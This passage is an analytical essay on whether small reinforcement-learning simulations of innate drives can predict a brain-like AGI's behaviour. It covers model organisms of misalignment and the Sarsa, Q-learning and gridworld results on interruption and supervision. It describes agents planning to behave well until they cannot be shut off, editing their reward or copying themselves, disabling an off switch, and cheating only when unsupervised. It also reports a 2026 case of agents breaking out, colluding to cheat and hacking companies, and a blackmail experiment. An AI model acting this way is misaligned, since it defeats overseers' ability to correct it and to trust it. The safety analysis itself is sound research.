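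Christov-Moore and colleagues cite several simulations in support. In one, an agent rewarded for keeping its future varied gave up some of its freedom of action so that a pet could move about more. The agent had no explicit goal of helping, but its designers had counted the pet's states as part of that variety. In another, agents helped only when their own reward included the partner's need, a result that Yoshida and Man also report.

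That finding fits the theory badly. If care grows out of an agent's interest in its own survival, agents without the coupling should sometimes help too. But Yoshida and Man's task did not test this fairly, because it gave a selfish agent no reason to keep its partner alive. In both simulations, the programmers had already made the other agent's condition count in the agent's objective. The simulations show that such an objective can produce help, but not that an agent would come to care about others simply because it was vulnerable.

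In the theory, care also depends on need. An agent that relies on others has reason to protect them, but an AGI might need people less as it grew more capable. A small simulation could easily miss this, because its designers decide how much the agents need each other. Christov-Moore and colleagues hope that the agent would come to include others in its sense of self, which might keep it caring about them after it stopped needing them. They admit that an agent with a drive to survive might resist being shut down, but think that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous. They present much of this as a possibility and propose simulations to study it.

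### What has to be true for the results to carry over

The behaviour of small agents can predict that of a brain-like AGI only if their learning algorithms turn drives into behaviour in similar ways. Cannell's best evidence concerns how brains and networks represent images and language, so it provides little information about the goals either develops. Pope's argument addresses values, but it applies best to systems that learn from prediction as well as reward.

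The drive must also have the same target in each new learner. For example, a signal meant to track people's wellbeing must not end up tracking their smiles or the apparent wellbeing of robots. The test worlds must also include the kinds of options that would change how the AGI satisfies the drive, unless the drive is general enough to handle options that nobody tested.

Cannell's plan also requires behaviour to change gradually as agents grow, so that researchers could see signs of a problem in one agent before training a more powerful one. If an agent started to behave differently only when it could overpower the people around it, tests on weaker agents would give no warning. Even the final simulations would help only if the agent believed its power in them was real.

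## The case that behaviour depends on an algorithm not yet invented

Byrnes doubts that today's agents can show how a brain-like AGI would treat people, but he isn't against simulations. In the exchange with Cannell he favoured sandbox tests before release, and in *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2025) he planned to spend part of 2026 working out which aspects of a design researchers could test in advance, and how. He rejects the inference that a drive would be safe in an AGI because it worked in a small agent.

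### An algorithm nobody has written down

The AGI Byrnes has in mind is a model-based actor-critic agent. The actor proposes actions, the critic (a learned value function) evaluates them, and a world model predicts where they would lead. The PPO agents in the food-sharing task have an actor and a critic but no world model. Engineers have built agents with all three parts, such as MuZero, but Byrnes thinks the brain uses a variant that nobody has yet worked out.

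*Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) says that today's reinforcement learning does very well in settings like chess and Pac-Man but fails in many others. Brains can learn from rare rewards in a complicated world, make long plans with many levels, and do something new on the first try, such as a moon landing or a palace coup. A brain-like AGI would also keep changing its own weights as it worked things out, with each discovery building on earlier ones.

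Those are mostly differences in competence, and they affect some findings more than others. The finding that a selfish agent won't feed a partner that can do nothing in return should hold for any competent learner. Findings that depend on how an agent learns, such as the failure of Metoyer's agents once they could reset their needs, are much less certain to hold.

Byrnes himself has given a reason to think that researchers can study drives separately from the learning algorithm. A reader asked whether he would publish what he learned about human social instincts, since publishing might help others build more capable AI. Byrnes expected to publish, because he thinks a learner becomes powerful with or without social instincts. He added that these instincts are probably more complicated than a single term in a reward function. Explaining them properly might require the fine details of the learning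 algorithm, but he thought this unlikely. He has also guessed that the genome builds compassion and norm-following into the brain's reward function with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code.

If he is right, researchers could write down a human-like drive before anyone knows the rest of the algorithm, and test it in the learning algorithms they already have. That weakens his case only partly, because describing a drive is easier than predicting its effects. A biologist can describe the hunger signal completely and still not know whether a hungry animal will forage, steal or store food for the winter.

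The algorithm may not stay unknown for long. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that other researchers also think something is missing. One is Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who has spent decades on loosely brain-inspired designs meant to learn from less data. There is plenty of room for improvement. Waymo's driving model has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, equivalent to hundreds of human lifetimes of driving, and its cars still sometimes drive in circles.

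Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted $a$ years will probably last about $a$ more. In its usual form, the chance of waiting longer than another $t$ years is

$$P(T > t) = \frac{a}{a+t}$$

Nine years have passed since the transformer, so there is a one in four chance of an equally important advance within three years. By the same rule, an advance as large as deep learning, which is sixteen years old, has a one in four chance of arriving within about five years. The rule is fitted to so few events that it gives only a rough guess, but that is enough to show that an algorithm not yet invented need not be far off.

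Once someone has the algorithm, researchers can repeat the food-sharing task with small versions of it, which will remove much of the uncertainty about learning. Byrnes expects them to have little time for this, because he thinks brain-like AI will become superintelligent very soon after it starts to work.

### The forecast that language models would plateau

This case matters only if AGI needs a different algorithm from the one behind language models. In December 2025 Byrnes guessed that language models would level off before they became AGI, though he admitted that they had not done so yet.

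AI progress did not plateau in 2026. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared real progress with *AI 2027*, their own scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence in a single year. They estimated that progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and by July they had raised the estimate to about 75 per cent. In September, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can explore unfamiliar environments without instructions, infer the goal, work out how things behave and make a plan, which are much the same abilities that Byrnes found lacking in today's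 reinforcement learners.

In June 2026 Byrnes wrote that he regretted the word "plateau", because language models might keep improving at some things and stay bad at others that matter more. He compared them to chess engines, which keep getting better at chess but will never take over the world. He sees language models as weakest at building up knowledge over long periods. He thinks millions of them sealed in a virtual world for thousands of years would not develop new sciences, though humanity in effect did. He doesn't think written notes would be enough, because a learner needs time to absorb a new idea before it can build on it. Byrnes (2026), in the December edition of *My AGI safety research*, still holds that the brain's learning algorithm is different from language models and more powerful.

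The revised claim is compatible with everything AI agents did in 2026, which makes it harder to test. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score counts against the idea that language models can't cope with novelty, but the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can build a science over centuries. Byrnes also believes that developers can't turn the later stages of language-model training into real continual learning. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten thought Byrnes might have good reasons for this but was not convinced, and Byrnes has said he doesn't plan to publish his full case.

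If he is wrong and a language model does become AGI, small reinforcement learners such as the food-sharing agents would be even less useful for predicting its behaviour than for predicting that of a brain-like AGI. They learn from reward alone, while a language model starts by imitating human text.

### When an agent can plan around correction

Silver and Sutton suggested that people could correct a badly chosen reward when they disliked its effects. Byrnes, replying in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), agrees that researchers work this way today. They train an agent and watch what it does. If they dislike its behaviour, they switch the agent off, change the reward or the environment, and train again. Metoyer did this by adding a small penalty for pressing the reset, which brought the agents back to solving the puzzle.

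Byrnes expects this loop to work for a good while and then fail catastrophically. An agent that is good at planning, and expects its programmers to stop it from doing what it wants, will make a plan that survives their interference, just as people pack a lunch when they think the cafeteria may be closed. The agent might plan to behave well until the programmers can no longer switch it off.

Bayes' rule shows what this does to a test. Let $C$ mean that the agent values its partner's welfare for its own sake, and $H$ that it helps during the test:

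$$\frac{P(C \mid H)}{P(\text{not } C \mid H)} = \frac{P(H \mid C)}{P(H \mid \text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)}$$

In the food-sharing task, agents without the coupling rarely passed food, so $P(H \mid \text{not } C)$ was low and helping was good evidence that the partner's need counted in the reward. But a capable agent that gains by looking kind will help whether or not it cares. $P(H \mid C)$ and $P(H \mid \text{not } C)$ are then both close to 1, so helping is almost no evidence that the agent cares.

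A 16-unit network can't scheme, so its behaviour is evidence about the network itself, undistorted by deception. It also has no opportunity to act as a schemer would. Yoshida and Man's discount factor gives their agents no reason to seek power now for a distant payoff, whereas Byrnes thinks an AGI would probably need long-term goals.

Some actions can't be corrected afterwards. A model-based agent chooses plans with its value function, and the reward function corrects that value function only after the agent has acted. Byrnes gives the example of people who refuse to try an addictive drug because they judge the plan to be bad, even though the drug would be rewarding. Some people who are already addicted take a medicine that makes the drug less rewarding, which amounts to editing their own reward function. That is good for them, but the programmers of an AGI would not want it to edit its reward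 function or copy itself to another computer. If it did, any correction would come too late. Researchers can restart a simulated world, so their agents never make a choice that can't be undone in this way.

A simulated failure is therefore a better guide to how an AGI would behave than a simulated success, provided the failure was caused by the reward and not the learning algorithm. Metoyer's agents failed because of their learning algorithm.

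The weakest part of this argument is its claim that bad behaviour would appear suddenly. An agent would probably get caught trying to hide bad behaviour before it became good at hiding it. Byrnes accepts that developers might get such warnings, but he expects them to patch each problem and carry on.

Language models are a partial test of this. In 2025 a reader asked Byrnes about o3, an OpenAI model that had been caught lying and cheating. Byrnes expected the loop to keep working for such models, and thought that companies would fix o3's dishonesty very soon and without new ideas. That did not happen. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), an update on the book of the same name, describes how OpenAI's agents began to break out onto the internet in May 2026. Over the summer, groups of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, and in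 July they began hacking other companies. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, and in August the public learned that things had been much worse than that account suggested.

Byrnes was too optimistic about language models, and agents can evade their developers' controls well before anyone builds a brain-like AGI. However, the developers discovered this and could still change the training and try again. This process was slower and more dangerous than he expected, but it had not failed in the irreversible way he predicts for brain-like AGI.

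### Choosing among bad rewards

Trial and error needs a set of options to try. In Silver and Sutton's plan, a neural network would build the reward out of measurable signals and adjust it in response to the user's feedback. Byrnes pictures a hundred signals $x_1, \dots, x_{100}$, such as heart rate, profit and exam results, each with an adjustable weight:

$$R_\theta = \theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2 + \dots + \theta_{100} x_{100}$$

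An agent rewarded for its user's fitness could force the user to exercise endlessly. If the reward counted steps on a wearable tracker, the agent could strap the tracker to a paint shaker. Also rewarding the user's approval would give the agent a reason to extort it. Byrnes calls the set of possible weightings of such rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit", and argues that if every weighting makes a capable agent dangerous, it doesn't matter how cleverly the system chooses among them.

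Simulations of innate drives search much smaller sets. Metoyer's has twelve adjustable numbers, and Yoshida and Man's has one, the coupling weight $w$. Yoshida and Man's reward counts the partner's energy and nothing else about the partner. A capable agent with that reward might lock its partner up and feed it on schedule, whatever the value of $w$. More experiments in the food-sharing task could determine more precisely which value produces the most sharing, but they would never reveal this behaviour, because the only actions in the task are eating and passing food.

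A reader similarly suggested to Byrnes that researchers could search for good reward functions in simulations with many agents. He replied that researchers first need theory to identify a set of reward functions, at least some of which would lead to an AGI that people would want to have around. He agrees that trial and error may then be needed. People differ in how strong their innate drives are, and he thinks almost any drive causes serious psychological trouble when it is extremely strong or extremely weak. Without data, he wouldn't know which strength in between to choose.

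Researchers can use simulations to set the strengths of drives they already have reason to trust, but the right strength for one learner may be wrong for another.

The snake-pit argument is valid, so its conclusion depends on whether every member of the set is bad. Byrnes supports this premise mostly by challenging Silver and Sutton to write down a reward function and promising to explain how an AI could game it. But a loophole does harm only if the agent finds it and wants to use it, and his own drug example shows that a learner can turn down something its reward function favours. Whether an AGI would do the same depends partly on the algorithm that hasn't been invented yet. Byrnes accepts that errors in what the agent learns to value might cancel errors in the reward, but that would take a lot of luck.

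He also doesn't think that all possible rewards are bad. Some people are kind, so he believes that a suitable reward function and training environment probably exist, though he accepts that there may be no practical version. He suspects that the human reward function responds partly to what a person is thinking, while the drives in the food-sharing task respond only to energy levels. If so, researchers have been testing the wrong sort of drive and could use simulations to test drives that respond to thoughts.

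### From the test to the world

Even a well-chosen drive could end up with the wrong target. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that feels compassion for other AIs but is indifferent to humans. Yoshida and Man's agents only met other simulated agents, so their results fit a drive to help similar agents as well as a drive to help anyone in need. More training with the same kind of partner would not distinguish the two. Varying the partners could help tell them apart, and a drive that failed to carry over to an unfamiliar partner would be a useful warning.

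Differences in power are harder to reproduce. In late 2025, Byrnes's biggest concern about giving an AGI human social instincts was that they might have good effects only in an agent that runs at human speed, lives in human society and faces others of comparable power. These conditions might have to last for as long as the AGI runs, and he doubted that this was feasible. In an online discussion of research on human prosociality, one commenter pointed out how badly people treat most animals other than pets, which gives some support to his concern.

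One suggestion from the discussion was to test this by training agents with very different amounts of computing power together and seeing whether the stronger ones stay kind. This is a good idea because it would show whether kindness weakens as the gap grows. But even the largest gap in such an experiment would be tiny compared with the one between a superintelligence and a person.

Another sceptic in that discussion expected the research to yield only toy models with very simple prosocial behaviour, which would be no help to an AI facing a hard moral dilemma or an unfamiliar situation. The sceptic thought such a failure would be a boring result, though seeing exactly how the models failed might have some value.

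The sceptic's prediction fits the results so far, since passing food to a hungry partner takes no moral judgement. But finding only simple kindness in a small agent may not help us judge whether its drive is any good. Byrnes argues that social instincts supply motives rather than abilities. If he is right, an AGI's judgement would come mostly from its general intelligence, and a 16-unit network would show only simple kindness even with a perfect drive.

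Good behaviour in a test may also not last. An AGI that keeps learning will think of new options and come to see its situation differently. Byrnes concludes that even if it has good intentions at one moment, "it becomes a different AGI as you run it". A test is therefore only indirect evidence about what the AGI will be like a year later.

### How much pessimism the unknowns allow

Unknown differences between today's agents and a brain-like AGI make confident pessimism harder to justify too. Yet Byrnes is confident that, unless someone invents a way to prevent it, such an AGI would lie, cheat and steal whenever that served its goals. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026), an imaginary optimist objects that Byrnes has no evidence for this and can't simply call it the default. Byrnes replies that there is no evidence of that type either way, and offers an argument.

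An AI that can found companies or invent new sciences must have some way of finding the rare actions that work. Byrnes thinks only two explanations are realistic. Either the AI imitates people, as language models mostly do, or it has goals and searches for ways to achieve them. A brain-like AGI would do the second. Such a search uses any means available unless the programmers build in something to prevent this, as evolution did by giving people social instincts.

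As evidence, Byrnes cites the experience of people who built reinforcement learners and planning programs before language models took over, and the many loopholes those programs exploited. So he, too, draws conclusions about an AGI from much simpler agents. He can reasonably reply that a powerful version of the missing algorithm would have to be good at finding actions that achieve its goals, whatever else was different about it. But Yoshida and Man can give the same reply, because an agent that is good at getting reward will feed its partner if that is the best way to get reward.

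A reader asked how Byrnes knew there were only two explanations. Another reader answered that no other method is known to work, and that a third would be beyond current understanding. This reply is weak because the algorithm in question is also beyond current understanding.

Byrnes also doubts that a language model would stay nice if it could keep learning indefinitely. Such learning needs some standard for deciding which new ideas to keep. He thinks this standard amounts to an objective, and that pursuing it would gradually replace the model's original niceness. That is plausible for skills and beliefs but less obvious for values, since a learner can find out that a theory is false without changing what it wants. One commenter replied that continual learning might even protect good values, because people interpret new experiences in light of what they already care about, which often strengthens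 those values. The commenter was writing about language models, but the same could be true of a brain-like AGI that started with good drives.

Some critics reject all forecasts of how an AGI would behave. In a talk, Sutton asked whether AIs are threatening us and said, "They don't even exist yet." Byrnes points out that Sutton willingly predicts what future AIs will be able to do by reasoning about their algorithms, and that we can reason about their motives in the same way. Byrnes is right, and for the same reason, nobody can dismiss forecasts based on simulations just because the AGI doesn't exist.

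Byrnes is much less certain about an AGI with carefully chosen drives than about one without them. In December 2025 he asked what would happen if an AGI had something like human social instincts, answered "Sorry, I don't know yet!", and planned to work on the question in 2026. He is also less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, partly because he expects programmers to choose an AGI's innate drives directly. Evolution had to shape human desires in two steps. It produced innate drives, and each person's learning then turned those drives into desires. Programmers would have to get only the second step right, which is the step the simulations try to study.

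## The case that simulations show mechanisms but do not give forecasts

Cannell and Byrnes disagree about whether a small agent's good behaviour is a reason to expect the same from an AGI. Researchers can also use the simulations without making any such forecast. On this view, a simulation shows how a drive produces some behaviour in one learner, and what an AGI would do with the same drive is a separate question. *Artificial Organisations* (2026), a study of multi-agent AI systems, defends model systems on similar grounds. It argues that they are useful because researchers can control the causes in them, even if they don't closely resemble the real thing, and that field tests must then establish whether a finding holds in practice.

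A small experiment can still refute a general claim. Metoyer's experiment, for example, showed that a bounded reward doesn't always keep an agent on task, though it might for a learner that finds the best policy.

An experiment can also expose a gap in a specification, as when the boat-racing agent circled for points and never finished the course.

Findings like these help programmers rule out drives. But programmers also have to choose one, and knowing that a drive could go wrong doesn't help them choose, because that is true of every candidate.

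### The extrapolator's circle

Toxicologists have a similar problem when they test a chemical on rats to find out whether it causes cancer in people. In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel examined how they solve it. The easiest policy is to assume that what holds in rats holds in people unless there is reason to think otherwise. As Trott points out in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, this policy is most permissive where people know least, because they can't list differences they haven't discovered. For a brain-like AGI, it would permit almost any extrapolation from the small agents, since nobody has written the algorithm they are supposed to resemble.

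A more careful toxicologist would first check that the chemical works the same way in rats and people. But to do that, she would have to know how it works in people, and then she wouldn't need to study rats. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle.

Another philosopher, Francesco Guala, treats each extrapolation as a hypothesis to test on the target itself. *Comparative process tracing* (Russo, 2009) describes an example that Guala and Steel both discuss. Economists tried out several auction designs in the laboratory before the US government used one to sell broadcasting licences in 1994, and the real auction went as they had expected. This approach works when people can recover from a failed test, but Byrnes worries that they might not be able to recover from one involving AGI.

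Steel's solution, comparative process tracing, is to compare the two species without tracing the whole process in people. A researcher first works out, step by step, how the chemical causes cancer in rats. She then checks in people only the steps where the species are likely to differ and where a difference would change the answer. Late steps can be especially informative, because differences earlier in the process may show up there.

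### Why rats were a better guide than mice

Steel's main example is aflatoxins, poisons made by moulds that grow on crops such as maize and peanuts. They cause cancer in rats, but tests on mice had found no such effect. People exposed to aflatoxins get more cancer, but that correlation could have had another cause, and researchers could not ethically settle the question by exposing people deliberately. They had to find out whether people respond to aflatoxins more like rats or more like mice.

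Researchers compared how mice, rats and people break down aflatoxins. The first phase is similar in all three, though faster in mice. In the second phase, mice detoxify aflatoxins very efficiently, while rats and people do not. In rats, what remains binds to DNA in the liver and causes a characteristic mutation, which researchers also found in human cells in a dish. The finding in rats therefore held in people, unlike the finding in mice. The mouse finding did not even hold for all mice, since aflatoxins can cause cancer in infant mice.

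The comparison gave less information about the size of the effect. Rats had much less of this DNA damage than human cells did, so the effect in people may be at least as large. But Trott notes that the rat cells were in living animals and the human cells were in a dish, which might explain the difference.

The philosophers LaFollette and Shanks are more pessimistic. In *Causal Disanalogy II*, they argue that evolutionary theory should lead us to expect causal differences between species, and that researchers have found such differences in fields from toxicology to stroke research. They conclude that animals are not strong causal models of human disease.

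Steel can accept that the differences exist, because his method only requires that none of them changes the answer. In return he settles for a weaker conclusion, which Russo explains. In simplified form, if a share $q_i$ of people have version $i$ of the mechanism, and exposure changes their risk by $e_i$, the average effect is

$$\bar{e} = \sum_i q_i\, e_i$$

This is positive if no version lowers the risk and at least some people have a version that raises it. A researcher can then infer that aflatoxins cause cancer in people, but not by how much they raise the risk.

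We might not be able to draw even this weak conclusion about an AGI with a drive to keep its partner fed. Such an AGI could bring people food, or it could lock them up and feed them. These behaviors have opposite effects on how well the AGI treats people, so we can't be sure whether the drive would make its treatment of them better or worse overall.

LaFollette and Shanks (1995) still call models "exceedingly valuable" for suggesting hypotheses, which is close to the middle view of simulations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) gives the example of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which helped biologists discover programmed cell death although its development does not mirror a human's.

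### The food-sharing agent, stage by stage

Steel's method can help show which findings about the food-sharing agent are likely to apply to a brain-like learner of the kind Byrnes describes. The table compares the two at five stages of their behaviour. The entries for the brain-like learner are inferences from Byrnes's theory.

| Stage | Food-sharing agent | Brain-like learner | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
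| Detecting the partner's state | The simulator supplies the partner's energy as a number | Innate circuits must pick out the other's state from the senses or from learned concepts | No |
| Computing reward | The fall in the agent's own need plus half the fall in its partner's | Programmers write the rule, and could write this one | Yes, if they choose it |
| Updating values | Actions that turn out better than expected become more likely | Also learns from errors in expected reward, but by an unknown rule | In outline |
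| Choosing | A network turns the current state directly into action probabilities | Predicts where plans would lead and picks one it values | No |
| Meeting a new situation | Can still only eat or pass food | Thinks of new options and keeps learning | No |

Programmers could copy the reward rule exactly from a simulation into a brain-like AGI, so findings that depend mainly on that rule are the most likely to carry over. One such finding is that a selfish agent gains nothing by feeding a helpless partner.

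This assumes that the rule gets the right input, and getting that input is the symbol grounding problem again. The version of the task in which agents infer their partner's state from outward expressions therefore models the first stage better than the basic version does.

The two learners update their values in similar ways, which suggests that either will tend to repeat what its drive has rewarded. But when several behaviours would earn the reward, this similarity isn't enough to predict which one the learner will adopt.

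How an AGI would treat people depends heavily on the last two stages, where the small agent is least like an AGI. Steel gives an example from social science, retold by Trott, of how much a new situation can matter. A government irrigation project let farmers in a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year, and at first both rich and poor gained. But landowners now had to harvest one crop quickly to plant the next, so they rented combine harvesters instead of hiring workers. Poor villagers lost wages, along with the feasts and harvest bonuses that landowners had offered to try to secure reliable workers. The landowners' motives may have stayed the same throughout. A simulation of the village before the project would have shown generous landowners, just as a small agent that needs its partner might look caring.

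Toxicologists could check a late stage by looking at DNA damage in human cells. The corresponding stage for an AGI is what it does in an unfamiliar situation, which is what we want to predict, and no part of an AGI exists to examine. The nearest substitute is the brain, since a brain-like AGI would by definition learn by similar principles. Researchers could compare how the small agents learn with how people and animals learn, which would give some evidence about an AGI before one exists. The comparison would help less with the reward, which programmers would write, or with situations that no human has ever been in.

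### Language models built to misbehave

AI safety researchers are having a similar debate about "model organisms", a term they borrowed from biology. It usually means language models deliberately trained to misbehave so that people can study the misbehaviour.

*Model Organisms of Misalignment*, which argued for this research, places demonstrations and forecasts on one scale. At the bottom, researchers train or prompt a model to misbehave, which shows only that the model can misbehave. Further up, the misbehaviour appears in conditions that favour it, then in ordinary training, and finally in training designed to prevent it. Results near the top are evidence of how likely the misbehaviour is.

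This is a fair objection to a strict version of the middle view, because evidence about likelihood comes in degrees. But judging how strong the evidence is requires knowing what ordinary training looks like. AI companies can compare an experiment with their own practice, but nobody knows how engineers would train a brain-like AGI, so researchers can't tell how strong the evidence from a simulated agent is.

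Many experiments are also less natural than they look. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The psychologist Herb Terrace recorded a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting his signs. Summerfield and colleagues think that some AI experiments have a similar flaw. In one, a language model blackmailed a fictional employee, but the researchers had written the story so that the model had no other way to reach its goal. The experiment shows that the model can produce blackmail, but it is weak evidence of how often the model would do so in a less contrived situation.

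OpenAI's agents hacked real companies in 2026, so the concern behind the scheming research was justified. But people learned this by watching the real systems, which they can't do with a brain-like AGI until one exists.

Summerfield and colleagues also ask for control conditions, and the food-sharing experiment has a good one, in which the coupling is switched off. This resembles a knockout, in which biologists disable one gene and see what changes. *On model organisms* contrasts knockouts with disease models, such as mice bred to get liver cancer, which may differ from human cancer. The post classes language models trained to misbehave with the disease models. The food-sharing agents are easier to interpret, because the programmers chose a reward and let the behaviour follow from it. But even a good control identifies a cause only in the learner that researchers tested.

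*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) found that models which behave alike can still differ internally. The researchers used seven training methods to give small language models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and tuned the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Yet tools for reading a model's internal activity revealed the quirk much more easily after some kinds of training than after others.

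Damage from training may be part of the reason. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compared two models that both showed a planted quirk about baking 71 per cent of the time. One answered ordinary questions normally, while the other kept repeating itself. Across 19 models, one of the reading tools tended to work better on those that had kept more of their general abilities. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports damage in other published models, though commenters disputed how strong the evidence was. Simulations of innate drives can have similar trouble; Pihlakas's agents mostly couldn't keep themselves fed.

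Mechanisms found in simulations may not carry over to a brain-like AGI either, which is a problem for the middle view too. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compares versions of the same language model trained on different harmful data. When researchers removed a pattern of internal activity linked to misbehaviour from the version trained on bad medical advice, it misbehaved less. When they instead removed the pattern they had found in a version trained on insecure code, the medical-advice version misbehaved more. A small agent and a brain-like AGI would have much less in common than these two versions, so anyone who finds a mechanism in the agent needs a further argument for expecting it in the AGI.

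Researchers can sometimes learn about a real system from a model that doesn't closely resemble it. Francis Rhys Ward's *Three types of model organism* describes "worst-case" organisms, which are designed to make a problem harder than it would be in reality. If a safety method works on them, there is good reason to expect it to work on the real system. Small agents with innate drives are closer to a best case because they are bad at finding loopholes, so a drive that causes no trouble in them may still cause trouble in an AGI.

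## Whether different learning rules turn the same drive into different behaviour

Most of the simulated agents described so far learn with PPO, while a brain-like AGI would learn by a rule that nobody has written down. Researchers can get some idea of how much the difference matters by giving two existing algorithms the same reward in the same world and comparing what the agents do, and by studying the brain's own rule.

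### One reward, two routes

Sutton and Barto's textbook includes a small world in which two learning rules produce different behaviour from the same reward. The agent has to cross a grid four cells high and twelve wide, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, and the ten cells in between are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for every step and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. The shortest route takes 13 steps and runs along the cliff edge, while a route along the top row takes 17.

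Both rules keep a table of values $Q(s,a)$, each an estimate of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After a step that brings reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, Q-learning updates the table like this:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

Sarsa differs in one term:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

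The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far one experience moves an estimate. Q-learning values the next state by the best action available there, even if the agent then takes a different one. Sarsa values the next state by the action $a'$ that the agent actually takes there. Researchers call Q-learning "off-policy" and Sarsa "on-policy", because Sarsa evaluates the agent's real behaviour, including its mistakes.

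The distinction matters because the agent explores by picking a random direction one time in ten, so each step along the edge has a 2.5 per cent chance of taking it off.

Suppose the agent steps onto an edge cell five steps from the goal, with no discounting. Walking on is worth −5, stepping back or away from the edge −7, and stepping off −113 (the fall plus 13 steps from the start). Q-learning takes the best of these, so it values the step onto this cell at −1 − 5 = −6. Sarsa averages over what the agent might do next:

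$$0.925 \times (-5) + 0.05 \times (-7) + 0.025 \times (-113) = -7.8$$

Adding the penalty for the step itself gives −8.8. A similar penalty arises at each of the ten edge cells, and together they are much larger than the penalty for a four-step detour. Sarsa therefore learns the safe path, while a Q-learning agent walks along the edge and sometimes falls off. According to slides from Tufts University, edge cells get lower values under Sarsa because the agent's own random steps make them risky.

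If exploration gradually declines to zero, both agents end up on the edge. With an exploration rate of $\varepsilon$, an agent walking along the edge loses about $10 \times \frac{\varepsilon}{4} \times 100 = 250\varepsilon$ points per crossing to falls. Walking one row higher takes two extra steps, so the detour stops being worthwhile once $\varepsilon$ drops below roughly 0.8 per cent. A researcher who compared the two agents early in training might conclude that one rule produces caution and the other recklessness, although the difference would later disappear.

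The difference between Sarsa and Q-learning would persist in an agent that never stopped exploring. A brain-like AGI would keep learning after release and might keep trying new things. If it had a drive against hurting people, it might learn to leave a margin for its own mistakes under a rule like Sarsa's, but under a rule like Q-learning's it might learn to work as close to people as would be safe if it never made mistakes. No experiment has tested this with a social drive.

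### Differences that training does not remove

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) compared two deep reinforcement learners in a set of small worlds. They were A2C, an on-policy actor-critic algorithm, and Rainbow, which combines deep Q-learning with several improvements. Each world had a visible reward, which the agents learned from, and a hidden score that measured what the designers wanted.

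In four of the worlds, both algorithms exploited the same flaws in the reward. One was a miniature of the boat race, where both agents stepped back and forth over a single tile to collect points. Across the other three, both took a forbidden short cut when no supervisor was present, pushed a box to where they could not retrieve it, and put a bucket over their heads so that dry tomato plants looked watered.

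In two other worlds, the agent's behaviour depended on the learning rule. In the first, the agent had to pass through a cell where a supervisor stopped it half the time, but it could take a longer route and press a button that disabled the interruption. A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow did not. In the second, the agent could drink whisky on its way to some gold. The whisky earned 5 points and the gold 50, but after drinking, the agent moved at random 90 per cent of the time. Rainbow drank the whisky, but it learned to walk around it when Leike and colleagues replaced its Q-learning update with a Sarsa update.

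Small details of the code mattered too. Rainbow also learned to avoid the whisky when its updates used rewards from three steps instead of one. It ignored the interruptions only because the researchers had made it learn from the action it carried out rather than the one it chose.

Leike and colleagues attributed these differences to whether an algorithm learns on-policy or off-policy. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that the differences depend on the equation that an algorithm's estimates satisfy once learning is complete, and that the on-policy/off-policy distinction doesn't predict them. Q-learning's equation assumes that the agent will be free to take its best action at the next step. They proved that, if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, Q-learning converges on the policy that would be best if nobody ever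 overrode the agent, so even unlimited training doesn't correct the assumption.

The policy Sarsa learns depends on which action its updates use. If they use the action the agent would have chosen next, Sarsa ends up with the same policy as Q-learning. If they use the action that was executed, it accounts for future interventions but not for one in the present step. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and favour those that collect the most reward, account for every kind of intervention.

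Langlois and Everitt also built a world with an imperfect supervisor. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and whether to do it honestly or exploit a flaw. In simulation, the agent gets 0 points for honest work and 1 for exploiting the flaw; in reality, it gets 2 and 3. If the agent chooses reality, the supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points. The table shows what each algorithm learned in this world, the off-switch world and a smaller version of the whisky world.

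| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, using chosen actions | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, using executed actions | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Works honestly | Exploits | Yes | No |

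In the supervised world, each algorithm gave the same result in all 100 of its runs after 10 million steps. Evolution strategies earned the most reward, by behaving well in the simulation and cheating in reality. The Q-learning agent got caught every time and never adapted. Langlois and Everitt consider it arguably preferable because its behaviour makes the flaw in the reward obvious, but the same failure to adapt leads it to drink the whisky.

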